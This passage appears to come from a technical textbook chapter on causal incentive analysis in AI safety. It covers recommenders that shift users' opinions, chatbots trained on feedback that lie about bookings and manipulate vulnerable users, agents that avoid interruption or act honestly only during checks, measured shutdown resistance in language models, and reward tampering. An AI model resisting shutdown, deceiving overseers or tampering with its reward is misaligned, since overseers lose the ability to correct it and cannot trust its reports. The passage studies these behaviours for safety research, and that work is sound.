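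An agent with a path-specific objective can still respond to changes that it did not seek. Farquhar and colleagues show this with an agent that is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent that computes its reward as if the person always stayed put takes the long path. But if this second agent sometimes acts at random and happens to push the person in, it then takes the short path, because the way is clear.

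The method makes a system safe only if the delicate variables are also *stable*, meaning that harm to them is unlikely unless something deliberately aims to cause it. The paper compares a stable variable to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Opinions may not be stable. Suppose moderate users in our example click on the polarising post with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. A recommender rewarded for predicted clicks will now show it simply because moderate users like it, and at q = 0.6 most of them will become extreme.

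Farquhar and colleagues credit the general point to Armstrong and Gorman, who argued that a system can systematically influence a variable without an incentive to do so, if the variable carries information about the utility. In the discussion of Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021), a commenter defended the redesign because it makes the agent indifferent to how opinions change. The commenter is right, and this indifference removes a reason to push opinions in a particular direction, but it also means that the recommender will not avoid a post because of its effect on people.

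### Which learners find the incentive

So far the recommender has been an optimal agent. Real systems learn, and designers often train them to maximise only the next reward, which might seem to remove the incentive to change users' opinions. Suppose the post changes the user's opinion after the click instead of before it, q is 0.6, and the recommender shows two posts in a row. Two calm posts get an average of 1 click. A polarising post, followed by whichever post then suits the user, gets an average of 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.04. A recommender that counts both clicks will therefore start a moderate user with the polarising post, while one that counts only the next click will show the calm post.

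Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners that are supposed to ignore the future do. They distinguish between an incentive that is present, one that the learning algorithm reveals to the learner, and one that the learner pursues. An incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn the incentivised behaviour at above-chance levels even with unlimited training.

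In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. In another, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so an agent that maximises only the current reward should always defect. A learner fails either test if it gives up present performance to do better later.

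Ordinary learners passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner was still optimising only its current reward, but the selection process favoured learners that had given up reward earlier and gained from it later.

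This happened even when selection took place after every step. The researchers' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards when selection happens. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can be misled by the same correlation. When set to ignore future rewards and run without population-based training, it failed in three of five runs, cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

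Learners that passed and learners that failed had the same diagram, reward and intended horizon, so an analyst can't tell which incentives a system will act on without also looking at the training process.

A countermeasure called context swapping rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investments benefit the next one to arrive. In both tests it reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary learners, but with ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

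They then simulated a news recommender. Users become more interested in whatever topic it shows them, and they use the service more if they like what they see. The recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Across 20 matched trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed users' interests and the mix of users more than ordinary training did. An accurate recommender changes its users more in any case, so it is more informative to compare the two methods at equal accuracy. In that comparison, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy exceeded 60%, and less below that. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

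Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test path-specific objectives. They treated users' interests, but not users' loyalty to the service, as delicate, since a recommender may legitimately earn loyalty by being useful. They changed only the score that decides which recommenders to copy, and ran each method with 100 random seeds. All three ways of estimating the default reduced the change in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping looked effective at first but led to more change in the end.

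None of the methods stopped the change entirely. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some change, because the simulated users always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender shows users the same topics more often, so it changes users faster, whether or not it has an incentive to.

### Estimating the change before deployment

If removing the incentive isn't enough, designers need to know how much a recommender would change its users, which again requires estimating q. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose learning q from logs of people using earlier recommenders. They train a model to infer each user's current preferences from past choices, given an assumption about how preferences determine choices. They then run the model forward with a new recommender to predict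 how those preferences would change.

They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. The simulated users choose less randomly when they hold certain preferences, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences. They compared a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten steps. They also trained versions with a penalty for changing users' preferences.

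They evaluated each item a user chose by the user's preferences at the time, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender. They call these last preferences natural preferences.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
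| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its users ended up choosing things that had no value by their initial preferences. With the penalty, it lost some engagement but stayed much closer to both of the other standards. The sum in the last row is high partly because the penalised recommenders are trained to maximise it.

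The more useful result for prediction comes from a long-term recommender trained entirely on the learned model of users. On the actual simulated users, it scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without. The learned model overestimated the sum for the unpenalised long-term recommender in the table, giving 8.91 when the true value was 6.33, but it ranked the recommenders correctly. So within this simulation, the researchers could tell from past data which recommender would do more harm. They warn that real preferences are likely to change in more complex ways, and that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

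A penalty also differs from a path-specific objective in giving the recommender a reason to keep people's preferences where they are. Krueger and colleagues think this is often worse than no incentive in either direction, since people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments. Carroll and colleagues agree that a recommender should not try to keep preferences static, so they included natural preferences in the objective. They point out that even myopic recommenders, which are not supposed to have an incentive to manipulate, can influence users in undesirable ways.

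*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) also trains a recommender on simulated users. Its model predicts how users will respond to recommendations and updates those predictions as their history changes. When the researchers changed five-star ratings in a user's history to one star, the predicted interest in related items fell sharply. Updating the predictions makes the simulation more realistic over several turns. But unlike with the frozen model that Everitt and colleagues suggested, a recommender trained over several turns can then gain by shaping the user's history.

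### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Language models can be used to test richer behaviour than choosing a topic. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, who talked about personal problems, sought advice about a risky action, asked political questions, or tried to make a booking with a tool that fails.

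Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, agreed with extreme political views, and left out the risks when users were unsure whether to do something harmful. It also told users that their bookings had succeeded. The larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

These behaviours come from different incentives. In the booking conversations, the chatbot's message affects what the user believes, and the user's belief affects the rating. In the advice conversations, the message affects what the user does, and the outcome affects later ratings. Both fit the criterion for an instrumental control incentive. The conversations about personal problems lasted a single turn, and the users already wanted the chatbot's approval. The chatbot could get a good rating without changing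 anyone's mind, as long as it could tell which users would rate encouragement highly. This is a response incentive on the user's vulnerability, and a reward based on a frozen model of the user's preferences would not remove it.

To test this kind of targeting, the researchers made most simulated users rate responses sensibly. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from clues in their background information and to behave well with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity gave the same results as before training.

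Attempts to prevent the problem had limited success. Mixing safety data into the training improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests but made little difference to the conversations about personal problems, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to influence the rating by talking users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

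These results have two limitations. The users were simulated, although Williams and colleagues argue that it is enough if a small minority of real users would give such ratings. The chatbot also learned these behaviours from conversations of only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten steps was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow changes in opinion, which were the original worry about recommenders.

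Later work is still limited by its use of simulated people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trains language models that compete for the approval of a simulated audience. It notes that such an audience may prefer messages that resemble its own style, and that real people can use outside knowledge to penalise fabricated claims, which might reduce the problem.

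## An agent that can avoid being interrupted

A recommender can gain by influencing what its users think. An agent can also gain by influencing whether anyone is able to stop it.

Suppose a delivery robot earns a utility of 1 for crossing a hall and 0 if a supervisor stops it, which happens on half of its trips. The robot then gets a new action, a detour that takes it out of the supervisor's reach but lowers its utility by 0.2. In the diagram, the robot's choice of route affects whether the supervisor stops it, which affects whether it gets across, which affects its utility. Another arrow runs directly from the route to the utility because the detour itself lowers utility.

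The direct route earns 0.5 on average and the detour earns 0.8, so an optimal robot takes the detour. The diagram has a directed path from the decision through the override to the utility, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the override. The incentive is present with these numbers because the robot would earn only 0.3 if it took the detour and the supervisor still stopped it half the time. If the delivery is worth 1, an optimal robot takes the detour whenever the chance of an override on the direct route is greater than the utility lost by taking the detour, even if it has no wish to survive.

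Thornley proved a general result of this kind in 2024. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to get if nobody presses its shutdown button to what it expects if somebody does will reliably act to prevent the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out and criticises this theorem. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about outcomes, and not about whether it has interfered with the button. A robot that counted interference as a loss of more than 0.3 would take the direct route.

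### Learning when a supervisor changes the actions

These predictions are for an optimal agent. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that a robot that had to learn from experience would behave differently depending on its learning algorithm.

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The model assumes that whatever action the agent chooses is the one that happens. A modified-action Markov decision process drops this assumption by adding a function

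$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. In the hall, this function turns "go" into "stop" half the time. Because it takes the whole policy as an input, an override can also depend on what the agent would do elsewhere. For example, a supervisor might run the policy in a simulation and step in if it misbehaves there. The same model covers faulty motors and damage that an agent does to itself.

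An agent can avoid overrides in two ways. It can steer towards states where they are less likely, as the robot does when it takes the detour. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also choose its current action, or shape its policy, so that it doesn't trigger an override, for example by adopting a policy that falsely appears interpretable to an overseer. The incentive to do this is an adversarial policy incentive.

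Three of the four algorithms in the paper keep a table of values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step they update the table by the same rule:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here a is the action that actually took place, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. The algorithms differ only in the next action, a′, that they use to estimate what will follow:

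- Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in the next state.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not that action takes place.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that takes place, including any override.

The fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, keeps no such table. It tries out whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward.

We can apply the rule to the robot, ignoring discounting. The robot earns 1 whenever it carries out "go" in the hall, so all three tables give "go" a value of 1. When the supervisor turns "go" into "stop", the algorithm updates the value of "stop" and leaves the value of "go" unchanged. Q-learning computes the value of the direct route as if the robot will take the best action in the hall, so the direct route gets a value of 1 and the detour gets 0.8. The robot takes the direct route and earns 0.5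 on average, and more training does not change this. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same values once its policy has settled on "go".

Empirical Sarsa learns that "stop" follows the direct route half the time, so it values that route at 0.5 and takes the detour. The evolution strategy also takes the detour, because the detour's average reward is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the direct route. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not for an override of its current action, so it has an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive. The evolution strategy accounts for both kinds of override and has both incentives. Empirical Sarsa may also never converge, since for some tasks no policy satisfies its equations.

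The result for Q-learning depends on which action the algorithm records when the supervisor stops the robot. If it still records "go", the value of "go" in the hall falls to 0.5, and Q-learning takes the detour too. Designers can choose which action to record as long as the override depends only on the current state and what the agent would do there.

Leike and colleagues had earlier proposed that Q-learning ignores interruptions because it is off-policy, meaning that it learns about a different policy from the one it follows. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, since it learns about its own policy and still ignores interruptions.

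### Caught, careful or deceptive

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in a task where a supervisor checks the agent by simulation. The agent chooses between a simulated and a real version of a job, but 10% of the time it gets the version it didn't choose. In either version it can do the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. When the agent enters the real version, the supervisor checks what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the job and the agent receives −3.

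Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs:

- Q-learning and virtual Sarsa chose the real job and tried to exploit the flaw in both versions. The supervisor caught them almost every time, for an average of about −2.6.
- Empirical Sarsa also exploited the flaw in both versions, but chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes. This earns about 0.6.
- The evolution strategy chose the real job, behaved honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. This earns about 2.7, compared with 1.8 for an agent that always works honestly.

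Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low scores, because their failures show the supervisor that something is wrong with the reward, while the evolution strategy scores highest by looking cooperative during the check.

They also used two small grid tasks by Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves are random. The table combines the results with the calculations for the robot.

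| Algorithm | Direct route | Detour | Robot's choice | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 | 0.8 | Direct | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | 1 | 0.8 | Direct | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.5 | 0.8 | Detour | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | 0.5 | 0.8 | Detour | Yes | No |

The algorithms that leave the off switch alone also drink the whisky, both because they don't account for changes to their actions, whether the cause is a supervisor or their own mistake. Virtual Sarsa was a partial exception. It became more likely to disable the switch late in training, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to unstable training.

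The four algorithms faced the same environment and reward, but two behaved in the opposite way to the other two. A diagram of the environment gives the right prediction only for learners that optimise what happens in that environment. Langlois and Everitt therefore draw the problem that each algorithm in effect solves, which may differ from the real one. In the diagram for Q-learning, the policy determines the action without any override, so there is no response incentive on the override function. But an analyst has to work out what the algorithm converges to before drawing this diagram, so the diagram mostly records what the analyst has already worked out.

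*Discovering Agents* (2022) instead models only the environment. The agent's decision affects the next state only through a chance variable for the action after any override, and the agent does not observe the override before deciding. This makes it clearer what the agent knows, but the model cannot distinguish between the four learners.

As with the hidden incentives in recommenders, the training process determines whether the learner acts on an incentive, but here we can trace the difference to a single term in the update rule. The proofs apply to learners that keep a separate value for every state and action and try every action in every state infinitely often. Overrides can break the second condition by preventing some actions from ever being taken. The proofs don't guarantee that a neural network trained by Q-learning would ignore its supervisor. They also cover only overrides during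 training, not a supervisor who first steps in after the policy is frozen.

### A reason to defer

With Q-learning, the robot accepts overrides because it ignores them. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for an agent that takes its supervisor into account and still has a reason to leave the off switch alone. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

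Suppose the robot believes that crossing the hall is worth 1 to the human with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2, perhaps because someone is asleep there. Bypassing the human is now free, and has an expected value of 0.4. If the robot waits, a rational human lets it go ahead only when crossing is good, so waiting is worth 0.8. In general, the incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

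where U is the value of the action to the human and $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the human allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The argument is the same as for value of information. The human's choice tells the robot whether the action is good, and the robot can never lose by learning this before it acts.

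This depends on the override carrying information about what the delivery is worth. The supervisor in the original example stopped the robot on half its trips, whatever the delivery was worth. For a robot with the beliefs above, waiting for that supervisor would be worth 0.2, so it would do better to bypass them.

Real people fall between these extremes. If the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.56 and the robot still defers. At 40% it is worth 0.32, and the robot bypasses the human. The switch comes at an error rate of one third. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper derives

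$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's choice depends on the action's value. The second is what the robot would lose if those corrections were random. Ignoring the human can be the right thing to do. The authors give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

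The main objection is that the robot may bypass the human when its beliefs are wrong. Suppose it mistakenly thinks there is a 1% chance that crossing is harmful. Bypassing the human then has an expected value of 0.97, and the robot will do so if it thinks the human errs more than about 2% of the time. It would ignore the human even if crossing really were harmful, which is when the off switch matters most. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) makes this criticism of the wider approach, in which an agent learns a person's values by observing their behaviour. An inaccurate prior can lead such an agent to ignore the instructions meant to correct it.

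Making the robot very uncertain does not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in simulations that more uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait but makes it less useful. The loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn about the human's values only from the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

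*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who first signals a preference and a robot that uses the signal to estimate what the human wants. If the human is not fully rational, the robot will not leave the switch alone unless it is uncertain about what the human wants. The paper therefore warns against building such systems on machine learning models that don't represent uncertainty. Its example assumes that the robot and the human know each other's prior, which the paper acknowledges is unlikely in practice.

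### Shutdown games

Carey and Everitt start from what control requires, without assuming anything about why the agent behaves as it does. In their diagram, the agent makes two decisions, with a human instruction between them. The first decision may influence the instruction, and the second may influence whether the agent shuts down, which affects the human's utility. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls these models shutdown games. In the running example, a chatbot whose goal is to keep a user talking might shape the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new window after they do.

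The agent satisfies the definition of control, called shutdown instructability, if three conditions hold:

- It is *obedient*: it always shuts down if someone tells it to. This must be true even if the instruction never comes in practice, so an agent cannot pass by making sure that nobody asks.
- It ensures that the human is *vigilant*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue is worse for them in expectation than shutting it down.
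- It is *cautious*: shutting it down leaves the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0. Without this condition, the agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Together these guarantee that the agent does not harm the human in expectation. If continuing is worse than shutting down, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies, so the agent continues only when that is at least as good as shutting down. The human's expected utility is therefore at least that of shutdown, which is at least 0 by caution.

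An agent could instead work out for itself when to shut down. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and does the opposite of what they ask, but still shuts down whenever that is best for the user. If the user changes their mind and wants the chatbot to obey, it will still do the opposite, and the user would be better off with no chatbot. They prove that an obedient agent that ensures vigilance avoids this problem whenever a person's values and behaviour change in ways that leave the person vigilant.

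Causal indifference is one of the existing methods that come close to meeting the conditions. It is a path-specific objective that leaves out the agent's influence on the instruction. It scores each plan as if the instruction to continue had come, and again as if the instruction to shut down had come. The delivery robot would score the direct route at 1 and the detour at 0.8, and would be penalised for any plan that left it unable to stop. Q-learning gives the same scores, but here they come from the objective. The method gives the agent no reason to keep the human informed, so the human may not know when to press the button.

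The main objection to shutdown games, which Carey and Everitt raise themselves, is that vigilance and caution are defined in terms of what is truly good for the human. Their algorithm maximises reward subject to the three conditions, so it needs to know the human's utility function. If designers had that function, they could build an agent to maximise it and would have little need for instructions. In practice they would have to use substitutes, such as other AI systems that debate a plan, or a preference for actions with small or reversible effects. The theorem requires vigilance with certainty, and nobody has shown how close the substitutes come to meeting that requirement.

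### Do language models accept shutdown?

Researchers can test obedience without knowing what is good for the user. Thorstad considers a test by Schlatter and colleagues (2026) the most comprehensive so far. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it answered further questions. The three most capable models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time when they had no instructions to accept shutdown.

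Instructions changed these rates greatly. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 resisted 0% of the time, o3 2% and Grok 4 72%. When the prompt added that they should comply even if this interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Thorstad also cites a test by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in which three leading models stopped resisting altogether after the researchers told them exactly how to comply. The models also accepted shutdown when told that a more capable system would replace them.

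These results fit the delivery robot example quite well. A prompt that gives shutdown priority changes what the model is trying to achieve, much like a penalty on the detour, so we would expect resistance to fall if the model was protecting its task. We would also expect it to fall if the model had misread an ambiguous request, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations from the rates alone. The replacement result is some evidence against a desire to survive, since a model with that desire would have had more reason to resist.

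Thorstad thinks the test gives little support to the claim that future systems would resist shutdown when doing so would cause a catastrophe. The test covers a single harmless task, and when models were instructed to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from one model. These are fair limits on what the test can show, but most real tasks come without an instruction about shutdown, and the high rates of resistance without one suggest that developers need to include it.

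*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation in language models and rates the evidence as weakly positive. One study tested 16 models in crises where a harmful action was the only way to preserve the model's goal, so the models may only have been solving the immediate problem. Neither study tested whether models take preventive action well in advance, as the robot does with its detour.

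Designers can also build acceptance of shutdown into the goal itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gave language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models tried to avoid shutdown far less often when prompted with a goal rewritten to accept updates and shutdown than when prompted with the original goal.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) measured compliance during more ordinary work. Seven models received explicit instructions about shutdown and could check that a request was genuine. They failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on conversations from real developers' work. Rates varied widely between models. On the developer conversations, Qwen failed to comply 6.1% of the time, Kimi 1.8% and DeepSeek 1.7%, while the other four always complied. Kimi's rate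 was 0.3% on the software problems but 3.9% on the command-line tasks, so a good result in one setting did not guarantee a good result in another. Most failures on the two benchmarks involved neither an explicit refusal nor a request to delay, so a monitor that looked only for those would have missed them.

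## An agent that can affect its own reward

The delivery robot avoided its supervisor so that it could finish the delivery and earn its reward. If it could also reach the program that calculates the reward, it could get the reward without making the delivery.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent gains from reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces its reward. Tampering differs from gaming a reward function, where the agent leaves that process alone and finds behaviour that the function scores too highly. A coding agent that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers is gaming its reward, while one that edits the grading program is tampering with it. The broader term *reward hacking* covers both.

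### Rocks and diamonds

In their running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid, and its user wants diamonds in the goal area. The reward at time t is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \cdot (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

where each Θ is a setting of +1 or −1. The user intends +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the settings start the wrong way round. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both. The grid also has a tile for each setting, which flips whenever the agent steps on its tile.

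The diagram has a state, an action, a pair of settings and a reward for each time step. An action affects the next state, which affects the reward. This path represents moving objects into the goal area. The action also affects the next settings, which gives a second path:

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

The settings lie on a directed path from the decision to a utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on them, just as the recommender's diagram admits one on its users' opinions. The user cares about what is in the goal area and so wants the agent to earn its reward only through the first path.

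Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. With the initial settings, the agent can earn 2 per step by collecting both rocks. After the user's correction, it can earn only 1 per step, by collecting the diamond. If it avoids the user and flips the diamond setting, both settings are +1 and it earns 3 per step by collecting everything. An optimal agent will do this if the episode lasts long enough for the extra reward to exceed the reward lost during the detour.

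To the agent, the tiles are another part of the world that affects its reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process is not enough to define tampering. The designers must first specify which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions it depends on. Here, the conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user or step on the tiles.

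### Scoring the future with today's reward function

One remedy, which Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite their own code, is to have the agent judge predicted futures with the reward function it has now. At time k it maximises

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

$\Theta_k$ is already fixed when the agent chooses. The agent gains nothing by flipping the diamond setting, because it still scores a diamond at −1 when it plans.

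One path through the settings remains, because the agent will choose its next action using whatever settings it has then. By changing the settings now, it can change what it does later. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to avoid the user. After a correction, it would take the rocks back out and push in the diamond. By its present settings, that is worth −1, compared with 2 for leaving the rocks in place. So it no longer uses the tiles to inflate its reward, but it stays away from the user to avoid correction and collects rocks.

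Alternatively, the agent can plan as if it will always keep its current settings. Its utility doesn't depend on future settings, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a change. It doesn't try to avoid the user, and once the user has corrected the settings, it collects diamonds. We saw the same difference between empirical Sarsa, which accounted for later overrides, and Q-learning, which did not. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some versions of Sarsa may naturally account for changes to the reward function, while Q-learning may ignore them.

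Alternatively, the agent can treat the user's corrections as evidence about an intended reward function that nobody can alter, much as the robot does in the off-switch game. If it trusts the user, it goes to the user as soon as possible.

| Agent | The user | The tiles | Collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises observed reward | Avoids | Flips | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses present settings, accounts for changes | Avoids | Leaves alone | Rocks |
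| Uses present settings, ignores changes | Does not avoid | Leaves alone | Diamonds |
| Learns the intended function | Seeks out | Leaves alone | Diamonds |

Using the present reward function has several drawbacks. The agent needs a model of the world good enough to predict future states, and a reward function that it can apply to those predictions. Designers must also choose between an agent that protects its reward function and one that lets the user change it, because an agent that doesn't resist corrections won't guard against accidental damage. An agent that doesn't resist corrections also doesn't prepare for them, so it may spend time moving rocks that it will later have to move back. An agent that learns the intended function can plan for several possibilities, but its designers must specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent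 may ignore a valid correction.

The guarantees also assume that there is no causal influence where the diagram has no arrow. For example, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

None of this prevents the agent from feeding false information to an unchanged reward function. In a second version of the example, the agent can cover parts of its camera's view with pictures of diamonds. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that remembers putting up the pictures has no reason to believe that they are diamonds. However, the reward function must be able to interpret the agent's beliefs, which may be difficult if they are the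 internal state of a neural network.

### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimises a reward signal, and they model agents that keep learning while in use. They expect many of their results to carry over to systems that developers train first and deploy later, but leave the details to future work.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputes the assumption that trained agents pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimizer if it reliably chose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

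The disagreement comes from what reward does during training. In REINFORCE, a simple method of the kind called policy gradients, the algorithm updates the policy's parameters θ after each action by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where R is the total reward that followed and α is the learning rate. Reward determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces an action, but the policy never receives it as an input. Training therefore strengthens whatever produced the rewarded actions, which may be a desire for diamonds, a habit of pushing shiny objects, or anything else that went along with reward.

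Suppose an agent has only two options, tampering for a reward of 3 or doing the task for a reward of 1. It tampers with probability p, which depends on a single parameter x through $p = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The average update to x is then proportional to

$$(3-1)\,p\,(1-p)$$

This is 0.5 when p is one half, about 0.02 when p is 1%, and zero when the agent never tampers. Training strengthens tampering the agent has tried, slowly at first, and has no effect on tampering it never tries. The diagram shows where training leads if the agent tries everything, while Turner's argument applies to agents that haven't.

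One reply is that many agents do use reward when they choose. A program that plans by predicting the reward of each possible move pursues reward in the ordinary sense, and the diagram applies to it directly. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note to his essay to say that it concerns policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. These include PPO, a widely used method for training neural networks.

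A second reply is that an agent can behave as if it wanted reward without representing it. In actor-critic methods, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them by predicting the reward. In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt and colleagues observe that the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world to get more reward, even though it only optimizes the critic's score. The diagram is therefore useful for predicting behaviour after long training in a familiar environment. It doesn't establish what the agent will do when a new way to tamper appears, because the critic has not learned to score it.

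The third reply, which concerns capable agents, comes from Everitt and colleagues' paper on reward tampering. They argue that an advanced system designed to maximise reward could work out how tampering would raise it, since people can. Such a system would not need to step on the tile by chance to learn what it does. But this assumes that the system aims for reward, which is the point in dispute.

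The two views lead to different predictions when tampering first becomes possible. Suppose we train an agent on a grid without tiles, then add the tiles and make sure it understands what they do.

| Situation | If the agent pursues reward | If reward only shaped its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | Goes to the tiles at once | Keeps collecting diamonds |
| Still learning, has never tried a tile | Goes to the tiles at once | Does not tamper until it steps on a tile by chance |
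| Still learning, has tampered by chance | Keeps tampering | Tampers more and more often |

An agent that values diamonds might even stay off the tiles, because later training on the wrong reward could change what it collects. Both views agree about the last row, so we can't tell which is right from finding that a system learned to exploit its reward during training.

### What experiments on language models show

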